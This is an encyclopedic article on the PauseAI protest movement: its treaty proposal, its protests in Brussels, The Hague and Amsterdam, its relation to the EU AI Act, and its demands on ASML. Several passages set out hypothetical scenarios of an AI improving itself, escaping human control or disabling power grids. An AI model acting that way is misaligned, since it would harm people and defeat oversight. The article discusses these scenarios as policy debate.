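# PauseAI protests and grassroots AI safety activism in Brussels and other European capitals

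## How PauseAI began and what it asks for

PauseAI is a protest movement that wants governments to stop companies from building more powerful general-purpose AI systems until someone can show that such systems are safe. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started it in Utrecht in May 2023. Its supporters have since demonstrated in Brussels, The Hague, Amsterdam, Paris, London and Stockholm, at first in very small numbers. Their main worry is existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. They expect it to come from superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. They want to halt frontier AI, the most capable general systems at a given time, but do not object to narrow tools such as software that finds tumours on a scan.

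### The alarm of early 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Much of the public worry that spring was about lost jobs and election disinformation, but some researchers feared something worse, that companies were racing to build machines nobody could control. Eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said governments should "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories would not agree quickly. The letter now has 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and two of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no pause followed. Timnit Gebru,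 who studies the ethics of AI, and others objected that the letter dwelt on science fiction and neglected the harm AI was already doing.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no specific policy proposal. Bengio signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google at the start of the month to speak about the danger, and by Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the companies in the AI race.

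PauseAI already existed by then. Its *FAQ* says that scientists and activists raised the alarm about extinction first and that AI companies joined in only at the end of May. This is its answer to sceptics, who often suspect that the companies invented the extinction story to make their products look impressive. The dates support PauseAI's account fairly well, with one exception that the group itself points out: Altman had written about the danger in 2015, before founding OpenAI.

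### Why Meindertsma stopped work

Meindertsma ran a software firm called Ontola and had earlier co-founded Argu, an online platform meant to involve citizens in political decisions. He first became worried about AI after reading *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In spring 2023 he put his job on hold. He explained his decision to the journalist Sophia Khatsenkova in the June 2023 Euronews article *Could AI lead us to extinction?*, saying that he saw "a real chance that in the next couple of months" somebody would invent a superintelligent machine and that he was "quite scared".

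Nobody invented one in those months. He was more specific about how things might go wrong than about when, and he drew on his own trade. He feared AI that could find zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws unknown to the software's makers. In Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, he guessed that one such flaw cost about $100,000 to find. If AI cut that to a few cents, attackers could exploit the flaws during the weeks defenders would still need to patch their systems.

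That argument is about very bad hacking. He makes the argument about extinction in a 2023 op-ed with Otto Barten, director of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory. Barten and Meindertsma start from an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Since that work includes AI research, the system could improve itself repeatedly until it was far more capable than its makers. It would then pursue whatever goal it had, perhaps a badly chosen or corrupted one, and humanity might die out as a side effect, just as farming kills off species that farmers have nothing against. People usually learn to handle a technology by trial and error, but with this one the first error could cause human extinction.

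They compare the contest to a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, whose win is predictable even though his moves are not. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, replied that he could easily beat a top chess program if it played without its queen, so the cleverer side can lose if it starts with fewer resources. That seems a fair objection to the analogy, though the point about having only one try does not depend on chess.

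Khatsenkova reported that the group had nearly 300 members by mid-June. PauseAI's *About Us* describes a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels that May as the group's first public action, but an old copy of its list of protests includes actions in London and San Francisco a few days earlier.

### The proposal

Behind the one-word demand on the placards is a design for a treaty, which the group keeps on its website and revises from time to time. In the version of 9 October, PauseAI (2024) sets it out roughly like this:

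1. Governments meet at a summit and agree on a treaty, which all member states of the United Nations sign.
2. The treaty sets up an international AI safety agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers need the agency's approval for training runs above a certain size. PauseAI suggests a line at one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.
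3. Developers may train the most powerful general systems only if they can guarantee safety. A system belongs to this class if it has more than 10¹² parameters, or if its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or if its makers expect it to surpass GPT-4.
4. Developers also need approval to release a model, and the agency gives it only after independent testers have looked for dangerous capabilities and found none.
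5. Inspectors check that nobody is training in secret, mainly by keeping track of the specialised chips that the work requires.

The licensing line in step 2 is a thousand times lower than the parameter limit in step 3, so the agency would examine many models that the ban would not cover. The older text of the ban compared new systems with GPT-4. PauseAI (2025) replaced that comparison with a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which is about what GPT-4 had scored. The threshold therefore stayed at the level of March 2023, and by late 2026 even cheap models meet it. PauseAI says in its FAQ that almost all existing AI would remain legal. That may well be true, since the rule concerns new training, but a treaty with these numbers would block the successors of many everyday products as well as frontier systems.

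It is harder to say when the pause would end. The Future of Life Institute had asked for at least six months. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* rejects any fixed term and proposes waiting for broad agreement that developers know how to build frontier AI safely. In the Greenberg interview, Meindertsma called this "provably safe", meaning a mathematical guarantee that a system will not, for instance, slip out of human control or help someone make a biological weapon. Greenberg pointed out that a flashlight is not provably safe either, because one can hit a person over the head with it. Meindertsma conceded that he did not know how to build a provably safe system, or even exactly how to define one. He defended the pause on the grounds that politicians can lift it whenever they like, whereas nobody can take back a superintelligence.

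This is a decent argument for caution, but it gives developers no test they could try to pass. PauseAI accepts that the ban would therefore be permanent if making AI reliably do what people want proves impossible.

PauseAI insists on democratic control as well as safety. In the April text, PauseAI (2026) describes one form of this control, in which a large enough coalition of opposing countries could veto the deployment of even a safe superhuman system and could object to the instructions or values its makers had given it. The demand for both safety and public consent has spread beyond PauseAI. The Future of Life Institute set similar conditions in a September 2025 statement, signed by 134,015 people, that calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus and strong public support.

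Enforcing a pause depends on controlling chips. PauseAI's volunteer-written *Building the Pause Button* puts the hardware for training GPT-4 at 25,000 Nvidia processors costing $10,000 each, or $250 million in total. Very few firms can supply such equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces roughly 90% of advanced chips. Governments could put pressure on these firms, and could require chips that report their location or that need a licence to run beyond a set limit. Inspectors could also draw on satellite images, electricity use, customs and bank records, visits to data centres and tips from whistleblowers. The paper acknowledges that a state can build underground, disable the trackers or refuse to let inspectors in.

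### Why a single country's pause would not do

PauseAI argues that a treaty is needed because companies and countries are racing to develop AI. Whoever speeds up keeps the profit or the strategic advantage, while the danger falls on everybody, so each competitor has a reason to carry on whatever the others do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A company that paused voluntarily would lose the market to its rivals, and a country that paused alone would face the same problem because, as Meindertsma told Khatsenkova, "Nations compete just like companies compete."

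PauseAI is not entirely consistent here. The same proposal urges the United States, or California alone, to pause right now. In *The Feasibility of a Pause*, the group even argues that an American ban would be enough for now, since China and everyone else "seem pretty far behind". As of December 2026, Chinese developers are only months behind, so a ban in the United States alone looks much less promising than it did.

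Most opponents doubt that rival states would agree to stop, or would keep their word if they did. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* considers a more careful version of the proposal, a coordinated and verified slowdown among the few actors at the frontier, but finds that even this rests on "a fragile assumption" that the world has the political capacity to stop. Some versions of the objection misread the proposal. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter repeatedly explains that the pause would be mutual, while the opponent keeps denouncing a unilateral one.

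PauseAI answers the worry that countries would cheat on a pause better than the worry that they would refuse to join one. A large training run needs special buildings and enormous amounts of power, which are hard to hide, and the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control enough of the chip supply to cut off a country that breaks the rules. PauseAI writes that economic sanctions might be enough to punish such a country, though "military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) lend this some support in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They worked out a comparable treaty and believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they warn that progress in AI could weaken it and say that the political will does not yet exist.

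China is the hard case among countries that might refuse to sign a treaty. PauseAI notes that China regulated chatbots early and strictly, that its government has special reason to fear a technology it cannot control, and that it was the only country to raise the possibility of a pause when the UN Security Council discussed AI. PauseAI reasons that China should therefore want a treaty if it bound everyone else too. That may be right, but a few remarks at the UN are weak evidence of what a government would give up, and the plan also relies on a chip blockade against China, whose signature it needs.

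The group also cites precedents, including the Montreal Protocol, which nearly eliminated the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. These precedents show that states can agree to give up a technology, but the biological weapons treaty is an awkward example because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret weapons programme.

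Closing the loopholes makes the ban wider. Chips would keep improving during a pause, so anyone who resumed training after ten years would have machines at least 16 times faster, which might cause a sudden leap in AI capabilities. PauseAI would therefore restrict hardware progress too. Better algorithms let smaller computers do the same work, so it would also consider limits on publishing them. The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a global pause is unlikely and that a successful one would be worse than none, because the institutions needed to police it would raise the risk of a permanent worldwide tyranny. PauseAI's 2026 veto for dissenting countries only partly addresses that concern, because it applies to the release of superhuman systems rather than the policing of a pause.

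The group hopes to supply the missing political will. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* describes the mission as creating a worldwide constituency strong enough to obtain a pause. Demonstrations are one way to do this, because journalists cover them, people start talking, and politicians notice.

### Rules for protesters

PauseAI asks everyone at its demonstrations to accept a code of conduct with eight rules. Protesters promise to avoid physical and verbal aggression, to treat police and passers-by with respect, and to report anyone who breaks the code. They agree to obey the law and to follow police instructions unless these conflict with their own rights or safety. They also agree to talk about solutions, under a rule called "Action over doom". PauseAI rejects violence partly because it believes violence is the quickest way to ruin its cause.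 The group has had a code of this kind from the beginning, and told people to read it before the Brussels protest in May 2023 (PauseAI, 2023).

Neither the code nor PauseAI's protest guide tells organisers to get a permit, but they do seek official permission at least sometimes. Before the Brussels demonstration of February 2026, PauseAI (2026) announced that the police had authorised it.

The guide says a protest by one person can be worth holding if the press comes. It advises organisers to write to journalists a day or two ahead and to keep swear words off signs, because newspapers may not print them. It also advises photographers to crop closely to make the scene "feel more crowded", so the group's own photographs may overstate attendance. The guide recommends choosing a place and date that suit the message, and two political calendars have provided plenty of dates.

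### The AI summits and the AI Act

The AI summits are meetings where governments discuss what to do about AI, with companies and researchers also present. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm. South Korea and Britain followed with one in Seoul in May 2024, France with one in Paris in February 2025, and India with one in New Delhi, which PauseAI listed for 16 to 20 February 2026. PauseAI had asked for a summit in its first weeks, and calls itself "so obsessed with summits" because it considers them the most likely place for governments to negotiate a treaty. PauseAI (2025) complained that the summits had produced nothing legally binding, and called for a faster treaty process that includes both the United States and China and that no single country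 can block.

The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and puts duties on others, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT, and lawmakers later added rules for general-purpose models. Two committees of the European Parliament backed a draft on 11 May 2023, and the full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June. Negotiators reached a deal that December, Parliament passed the final text on 13 March 2024, the member states' governments approved it on 21 May, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later, and a code of practice sets out how companies can meet them. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the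 same figure that PauseAI uses. Makers of such models must test them and reduce serious risks, but they don't need permission to train them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has been in force since 27 July. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and added a ban on apps that make fake nude images.

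## Brussels, May 2023: the protest at Microsoft and the AI Act's calendar

PauseAI demonstrated in Brussels on Tuesday 23 May 2023, twelve days after two European Parliament committees backed a draft of the AI Act. The protesters stood outside the Microsoft Innovation Center at 51 Rue Montoyer, a few minutes' walk from the Parliament, during an event on artificial intelligence. The organisers had asked people to come from 11:45 to 13:00 and sign up beforehand on the chat platform Discord.

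PauseAI picked Microsoft because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The group argued that Microsoft was in a race with Google and Anthropic, which gave all three companies an incentive to build more capable systems and do as little as possible about safety. It thought Microsoft was well placed to support a pause, but addressed its demands to politicians. It wanted "our governments (and the EU, specifically)" to organise a summit on the risks of AI, and to pause development "until we are sufficiently prepared". The announcement did not explain what being prepared would involve, and it included none of the numerical thresholds in the group's later treaty text.

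Very few people came to the Brussels protest. The next day, Politico ran a story by Gian Volpicelli headlined "The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels", and its web address contains the words "five of them", apparently from an earlier headline. Morgan Meaker wrote in a June 2023 Wired profile of the group, *Meet the AI Protest Group Campaigning Against Human Extinction*, that every protest up to then had drawn fewer than ten people.

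PauseAI's founder, Meindertsma, told Wired about contacts with the European Commission and the Dutch parliament. That would be fast for a movement a few weeks old, but this is his own account, and a contact can be anything from a meeting to a reply. He has since written that protests are a small part of PauseAI's work, and that most of its results came from volunteers writing to and meeting politicians.

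### Half of AI researchers and a 10% chance

The group issued a press release in Dutch and English. The release's main claim was that half of AI researchers saw "a 10% or greater chance" that superhuman AI would mean the end of humanity. The group then asked readers whether they would board an aeroplane if half of the aircraft engineers thought it had a 10% chance of crashing.

The figure matches the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies where AI is heading. AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. It received 738 replies, some partial, for a response rate of 17%. It asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely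 good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Of those who answered, 48% gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance.

PauseAI fairly rounded 48% to "half", but "the end of humanity" is a less fair rendering of "extremely bad", because extinction was only the survey's example of such an outcome. Someone who feared a permanent worldwide dictatorship could have given the same answer. PauseAI also left out that the median answer was 5% and that a quarter of respondents put the risk at zero. One could use the same data to make the much calmer-sounding claim that half of AI researchers think the chance is 5% or less.

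Another question in the survey comes closer to PauseAI's wording. AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely it was that a failure to control future AI would cause humanity's extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." The median was 10%, so at least half of that smaller group answered 10% or more. But when AI Impacts asked other respondents about the same outcome from AI advances in general, without mentioning control, the median was 5%. The broader question should have had a median at least as high, since losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause that outcome. AI Impacts suggests that the two random groups may have differed by chance, or that people may find a specific scenario more likely than a general one. Either way, the 10% figure is not very reliable.

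Another concern is who chooses to reply. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she guesses that such surveys attract junior people and people "keen to have their voices heard". Katja Grace, who led the survey, answers such criticism in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*, mostly with data from the larger 2023 edition. That year's invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Respondents who had hardly ever thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk, 5%, as everyone else. This is a good reply to the suspicion that worried people dominated the sample. Grace is more cautious about the forecasts themselves, which she calls "rough estimates".

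The aeroplane comparison therefore makes the number seem more reliable than it is. Aircraft engineers can work out a crash rate from tests and past crashes, whereas the researchers were guessing about a machine that nobody had built. The comparison also leaves out what the passengers stand to gain. On average, the people in the survey gave a 24% probability to an extremely good outcome and 14% to an extremely bad one. Still, a passenger who hears that the engineers can only guess has, if anything, more reason not to board, and nobody can opt out of the risk from AI while others go ahead. The comparison works as an argument for finding out more before going on. Before PauseAI used it, Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors had opened a New York Times essay that March with much the same image, and AI Impacts lists their essay among the articles that cite its survey.

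In the rest of the press release, PauseAI relied on well-known names. Besides Hinton and Bengio, it quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, and Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. Tallinn said he had never met anyone in an AI laboratory who put the risk from training the next generation of models below 1%. These quotations are slightly at odds with the group's later account, in which AI companies joined in raising the alarm only at the end of May. Altman, Musk, Gates and Tallinn were speaking for themselves, but all four had founded or financed a company in the AI race.

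PauseAI also pointed to a 2020 forecast that AI would pass university entrance exams by 2050, which GPT-4 had done in March 2023. It conceded that GPT-4 could not hack effectively or write computer viruses, but warned that these skills might be only a few innovations away. That warning has held up well. PauseAI also cited a recent American survey in which more than 60% of respondents favoured a pause.

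### Which protest came first

PauseAI's account of its own history starts with the Microsoft protest in Brussels, but its list of past protests includes two earlier ones, one at Google DeepMind in London from 19 to 22 May and one at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May.

PauseAI (2023) announced two-hour and three-hour gatherings outside DeepMind's office in King's Cross, London, on Friday 19 and Monday 22 May. On the weekend between, volunteers would stand outside a conference for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and many of whom worry about AI. The organisers hoped for up to 30 people at "this first protest" and considered making it weekly. They wanted a moratorium on artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what a human mind can do. They had a banner with the PauseAI logo but did not print placards in bulk, partly because they were not yet sure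 what to put on them.

The local press provides evidence beyond the plan that people turned up. Foot (2023), in *New Pause AI demand for moratorium*, wrote that the group "launched its first protest in May". Westminster Extra's *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI* describes the first British protest outside DeepMind, where Joseph Miller and Alistair Stewart set up a table and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies. Neither article gives the day, but both of the days planned for DeepMind fell before 23 May.

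By date, London was first, and Brussels was the first on the European mainland. It is hard to treat the earlier protests as unofficial, because PauseAI's own list marks two other events as "not officially PauseAI" and puts no such note beside London or San Francisco. A likelier explanation for the Brussels claim is that the group tells its history from the founder's perspective. Stewart was the contact for the London protest, and Brussels may have been the first that the Dutch founders ran themselves. Brussels was also the first to get much attention. Politico covered it, while the Islington Tribune was the only outlet to report the King's Cross protest, according to the Tribune's *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*.

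### Were the protests timed to votes on the AI Act?

Brussels was full of talk about the AI Act in May 2023. In the week of the protest, the chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company, met senior EU officials and promised an "AI pact", and Altman annoyed lawmakers by threatening to take OpenAI out of the EU. PauseAI's announcement and press release for its 23 May protest against the AI race do not mention the Act, even though the protest took place during this debate and a short walk from the Parliament.

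The dates of the other protests support the same conclusion. The table pairs each main decision on the Act with the protest closest in date on PauseAI's list.

| Decision on the AI Act | Nearest PauseAI protest | Target or occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May 2023: committee vote | 19 May 2023, London (8 days later) | Google DeepMind |
| 14 June 2023: vote of the full Parliament | 16 June 2023, Melbourne (2 days later) | A talk by Sam Altman |
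| December 2023: deal between negotiators | 1 November 2023, Bletchley Park (over a month earlier) | The first AI summit |
| 13 March 2024: Parliament passes the final text | 12 February 2024, San Francisco (30 days earlier) | OpenAI |
| 21 May 2024: member states' governments approve it | 13 May 2024, thirteen countries (8 days earlier) | The Seoul summit |

The protest that best matches the AI Act's calendar took place in Australia, so it would not have been organised to influence a vote in Strasbourg. The May 2024 protests were also close to a date in that calendar, since governments approved the Act on 21 May, but the Seoul summit opened the same day and may better explain their timing. TIME reported that the protests took place a week before the summit and that protesters demanded governments freeze work on new frontier models until companies agreed to thorough safety testing.

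The list that PauseAI kept at the time stops in February 2024, a month before Parliament's final vote. For the later period, the index of pages on its website gives the titles of its bigger protests. It has nothing for March 2024. Later titles cover the international protests of May and November 2024, the Paris summit in February 2025, Google DeepMind, and Amsterdam in December 2025. No title mentions a vote on the Act. When the group returned to Brussels in February 2026, it asked the EU to open negotiations on a global treaty (PauseAI, 2026). The index can miss a small local action on the day of a vote, but it makes a deliberate campaign around the votes very unlikely.

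PauseAI did schedule protests around political events, but not around the AI Act. At two protests outside the British Foreign Office in July 2023, it urged the UN Security Council to bring about a pause in the largest training runs. The second was on 18 July, the day the Council discussed AI. PauseAI had also planned a protest at the UN in New York that day but cancelled it. It timed other protests to the AI summits or, as in Melbourne, to Altman's travels.

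This fits what the group wanted. It believed that a pause in one place would fail, and the Parliament could at most regulate the European market. But lawmakers were deciding in those months what obligations the makers of general-purpose models would have to the public, and a movement worried about those models might have asked for tougher rules. Perhaps the group was too small, since it could bring fewer than ten people to a protest and had to choose its occasions.

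### What the press and a leading lawmaker made of it

Euronews published Khatsenkova's article on PauseAI on 14 June, the day of the vote in the full Parliament, but the article mentions neither the vote nor the AI Act. PauseAI lists it as coverage of the Microsoft protest, which it does not mention either. Khatsenkova described PauseAI as a group trying to lobby the EU to stop the roll-out of more powerful systems. Meindertsma's concern was that companies and governments might connect AI to power grids or weapons, which a superintelligent system could then shut down. Meindertsma wanted "one government to start, step up, organise a summit", and hoped the EU would take the lead.

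Khatsenkova gives the critics two short paragraphs near the end. Some, unnamed, think AI is too undeveloped to threaten our existence and that biased and incorrect answers are the bigger problem. This is a weak reply to PauseAI in general, since the group worries about systems that do not exist yet, but it was a rather strong reply to Meindertsma that June, because he had said that somebody might build a superintelligence within months. The only named critic is Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, who had mocked the extinction statement of 30 May as tech leaders overpromising their product. Her remark was aimed at the companies. PauseAI had no product to sell, so the criticism applies to it only if one thinks its volunteers had fallen for the companies' advertising.

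Three weeks after the vote, Vanham (2023), writing in Fortune's newsletter, asked Brando Benifei whether he shared Altman's fear of extinction. Benifei, an Italian social democrat, was one of the two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) in charge of the AI Act. "The existential risks that Sam Altman speaks about are there," he answered, but he also said that "reality is about what happens today, not apocalyptic scenarios". He was talking about Altman, not the five people in the Rue Montoyer, but his answer shows how hard it would have been to get a pause into the Act. The request for a summit was easier to meet, and governments met to discuss the risks of AI less than six months after the Brussels protest, though at Britain's invitation rather than the EU's.

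## The Hague and Amsterdam: protests aimed at the Dutch government and ASML

PauseAI began in the Netherlands but had protested in four other countries before it held a demonstration at home, on Friday 11 August 2023 in The Hague, the seat of the Dutch government and parliament. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), a group active mainly in Australia that publicised PauseAI's protests, listed the location as Wijnhaven, in the city centre near several ministries, and the time as 16:00 to 17:00. PauseAI announced that it would demand "a pause on dangerous AI development". In its next newsletter, Campaign for AI Safety reported speeches, flyers and conversations with local residents. It described the demand more mildly, as a call for the Dutch government to prioritise reducing the risks of AI.

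There was not much of a government to call on. Mark Rutte's cabinet had resigned in July, and parliament was in its summer recess.

The second protest in The Hague, on Saturday 21 October, was the Dutch part of an international protest ahead of the Bletchley Park summit. PauseAI (2023) asked policymakers worldwide to ban companies from building a superintelligence and to apply regulations and hardware restrictions before training starts. It asked people invited to the summit to put safety before economic growth. It made no separate demands of Dutch ministers or members of parliament, although a general election was a month away.

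Nobody seems to have published a head count for either protest, and no record of a reply from a minister or member of parliament has turned up. Both protests were probably small, since every PauseAI protest up to that June had drawn fewer than ten people. PauseAI's list of protests up to February 2024 includes no others in the Netherlands, and the titles of its later announcements do not mention The Hague. The international protests of May and November 2024 may have included a Dutch one.

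Dutch journalists took more interest in the activists than in their protests. On its press page, PauseAI names the protest covered in most of the British entries but in none of the Dutch ones. Several of the Dutch entries are interviews, including one in the newspaper NRC with three members. Van Heezik (2023), in *Losgeslagen superintelligentie*, a long and sceptical article in the weekly De Groene Amsterdammer, used protests in San Francisco and London to illustrate the movement's growth. PauseAI had called people to The Hague less than six weeks earlier. Van Heezik quoted Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology, who thinks superintelligence is a convenient subject for tech companies because it draws attention away from present problems and helps them avoid regulation. Like Whittaker's remark about the extinction statement, this criticism was aimed more at the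 companies than at PauseAI.

### Twenty-five people in Amsterdam

Two years later PauseAI made a demand specific to the Netherlands. On Saturday 13 December 2025 it protested in Amsterdam to urge the government and the chip-machine maker ASML to stop supplying companies developing superintelligence. PauseAI put the turnout at around 25, and there seems to be no independent count. It wanted ASML to sell only to customers who make a binding commitment to a moratorium on superintelligence, let an independent commission verify it, and impose the same terms on their own business customers.

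PauseAI announced the protest in its newsletter, *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, where it said the commission would be a Dutch regulator. It hoped press coverage would show how fragile the AI chip supply is, and therefore how feasible a global treaty would be. That coverage does not seem to have come, although ASML was in the news that week. Yang and Chen's *ASML faces scrutiny after report ties customers to China's military suppliers* reports that on 9 December the television programme Nieuwsuur linked at least one ASML customer to the Chinese military. The choice of city may not have helped either, because the government sits in The Hague and ASML is based in Veldhoven, near Eindhoven.

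### Why PauseAI chose ASML

A lithography machine projects a reduced image of a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The shorter the wavelength of the light, the finer the lines it can draw. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres in the best models. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, according to ORF Middle East's *ASML Bottleneck*, so chipmakers can fit more transistors on a chip and get more computing per watt.

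Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the beam with mirrors. It has more than 100,000 parts and ships in 40 freight containers, according to *The Chip-Making Machine at the Center of Chinese Dual-Use Concerns*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. A competitor would have to recreate the network of suppliers as well as the machine. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and ASML has owned about a quarter of Zeiss's chip-optics business since 2016. PauseAI thinks that probably no other company could make the mirrors, and that the Chinese firm SMEE, which is trying to catch up, is generations behind.

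ASML already turns some customers away, which PauseAI treats as a precedent. Its EUV machines need export permits, which the Dutch government does not grant for China. Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, dates the ban to 2019, when the government withdrew a licence after Rutte had visited the White House. In 2023 the government extended the restrictions to the most advanced DUV machines. According to IEP@BU's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*, the US government had argued that Chinese companies could also make advanced chips by combining DUV machines with other equipment, most of it American.

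PauseAI would use the same permits to address a different danger. AI companies depend on lithography machines that chipmakers buy. TSMC and Samsung use them to make processors designed by firms such as Nvidia, and three manufacturers use them to make the fast memory that AI processors need. If ASML stopped deliveries, these factories could keep producing but could not add EUV machines. The supply of AI chips would grow more slowly, and developers who want far more computing power for each new model would have to wait longer for it.

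### Would a supply stop work?

Using ASML to restrict AI development would work slowly. *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that Europe has this power but acknowledges that machines already in factories would keep running for a while. They need some maintenance and spare parts, though the post says it is unclear how much of this has to come from ASML. Meanwhile, better algorithms would get more out of existing chips, a problem PauseAI recognises in its treaty proposal.

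PauseAI has a faster method in mind, which is to use the remote shut-off switches that ASML has built into its machines, mostly in case China invades Taiwan. It says that in some important ways "the Pause button is already built". But the factories that make Nvidia's processors also make chips for Apple, so turning off the machines would stop far more than frontier AI. In Amsterdam, PauseAI asked only for conditions on supply.

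Those conditions would have to pass through several companies before reaching an AI developer, so PauseAI wants ASML's customers to be required to impose the same terms on their own customers. TSMC, ASML's largest customer, would have to refuse to supply Nvidia unless Nvidia refused to supply every AI company that would not sign. This is sensible in principle, and export rules often restrict resale in a similar way. But a Dutch regulator would have no authority in Taiwan or California beyond what the companies agreed to, and much of the computing power ends up in data centres that rent it out to many users.

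Elon Musk's plans may link ASML more directly to an AI developer. Musk's companies develop the chatbot Grok, and in June 2026 DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that Terafab, the chip factory he is planning in Texas, would need ASML's advanced machines. ASML had invited Musk to an event, which some employees said they would boycott because of his politics, not AI risk. Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten, Meindertsma's co-author on the 2023 op-ed, then argued in the newspaper de Volkskrant that ASML should sell its best machines only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely and under democratic control. Terafab was their main target. In *You can’t address AI’s risks by banning ASML’s exports*, an editorial in the trade magazine Bits&Chips, Van Gerven (2026) shared their concern but replied that only international agreements could meaningfully restrain AI.

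PauseAI more or less agrees, since it does not expect any single country to be able to carry out a pause. The Amsterdam demand therefore makes more sense as a way to get a treaty, and later to enforce it, than as a substitute for one.

American influence over ASML is a more serious difficulty than the length of the chain. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States can control goods made abroad if they rely on American technology, and an ASML division in San Diego builds the light source for every EUV machine. Casteels concludes that Washington, not The Hague, has the real power over the company. But the rule lets Washington block sales, which is compatible with PauseAI's aim of reducing them. Washington has no obvious legal way to make ASML deliver a machine that the Dutch government refuses to license.

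The United States could retaliate, since most of the companies that PauseAI wants to cut off are American. It could withhold the light source for ASML's machines, without which ASML has nothing to sell. The United States has bargained hard over ASML before. According to IEP@BU, it even made its support for Ukraine part of the negotiations in the 2023 talks on DUV machines.

Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, argue that the United States also depends on the Netherlands, because it needs Dutch cooperation to keep advanced machines out of China, and that this gives Europe leverage. Casteels objects that export control is a national power under EU law, so the leverage belongs to the Netherlands, which can replace American markets and components much less easily than the United States can do without Dutch consent. PauseAI took the ASML argument to members of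 the European Parliament in February 2026, but the members could do little more about export controls than put pressure on the Dutch government.

The Dutch government would be risking a great deal of money. ASML sold €32.7 billion worth of goods and services in 2025, NL Times reported, and less than 1% of its revenue came from Europe. For nearly all its customers, a Dutch moratorium would therefore be a foreign government's demand. Even talk of a slowdown makes investors nervous. Amsterdam's chip shares fell sharply on 14 September 2026 after large AI companies called for one, according to Nieuws.nl's *Chipbedrijven omlaag op beurs na oproep om AI-opmars te vertragen* (2026).

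PauseAI answers that its conditions would leave room for useful AI, such as medical research and climate modelling. ASML could keep selling to anyone who accepted the conditions, but this helps only if the big chipmakers accept them. In its account of the protest, PauseAI does not discuss what would happen to Dutch jobs and tax revenue if they refused.

### The politicians' priorities

Neither ASML nor the government appears to have replied to the 25 protesters. Dutch politicians spent much of the following year defending ASML's right to export. In April 2026 members of the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would ban the sale and servicing of advanced machines to Chinese chipmakers and give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma,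 went to Washington in June to lobby against the bill and on the same trip signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips and AI. In November the cabinet rejected the bill because of the risks to sovereignty and the economy, according to *Kabinet wijst Amerikaanse MATCH Act over ASML-export af* (IO+, 2026).

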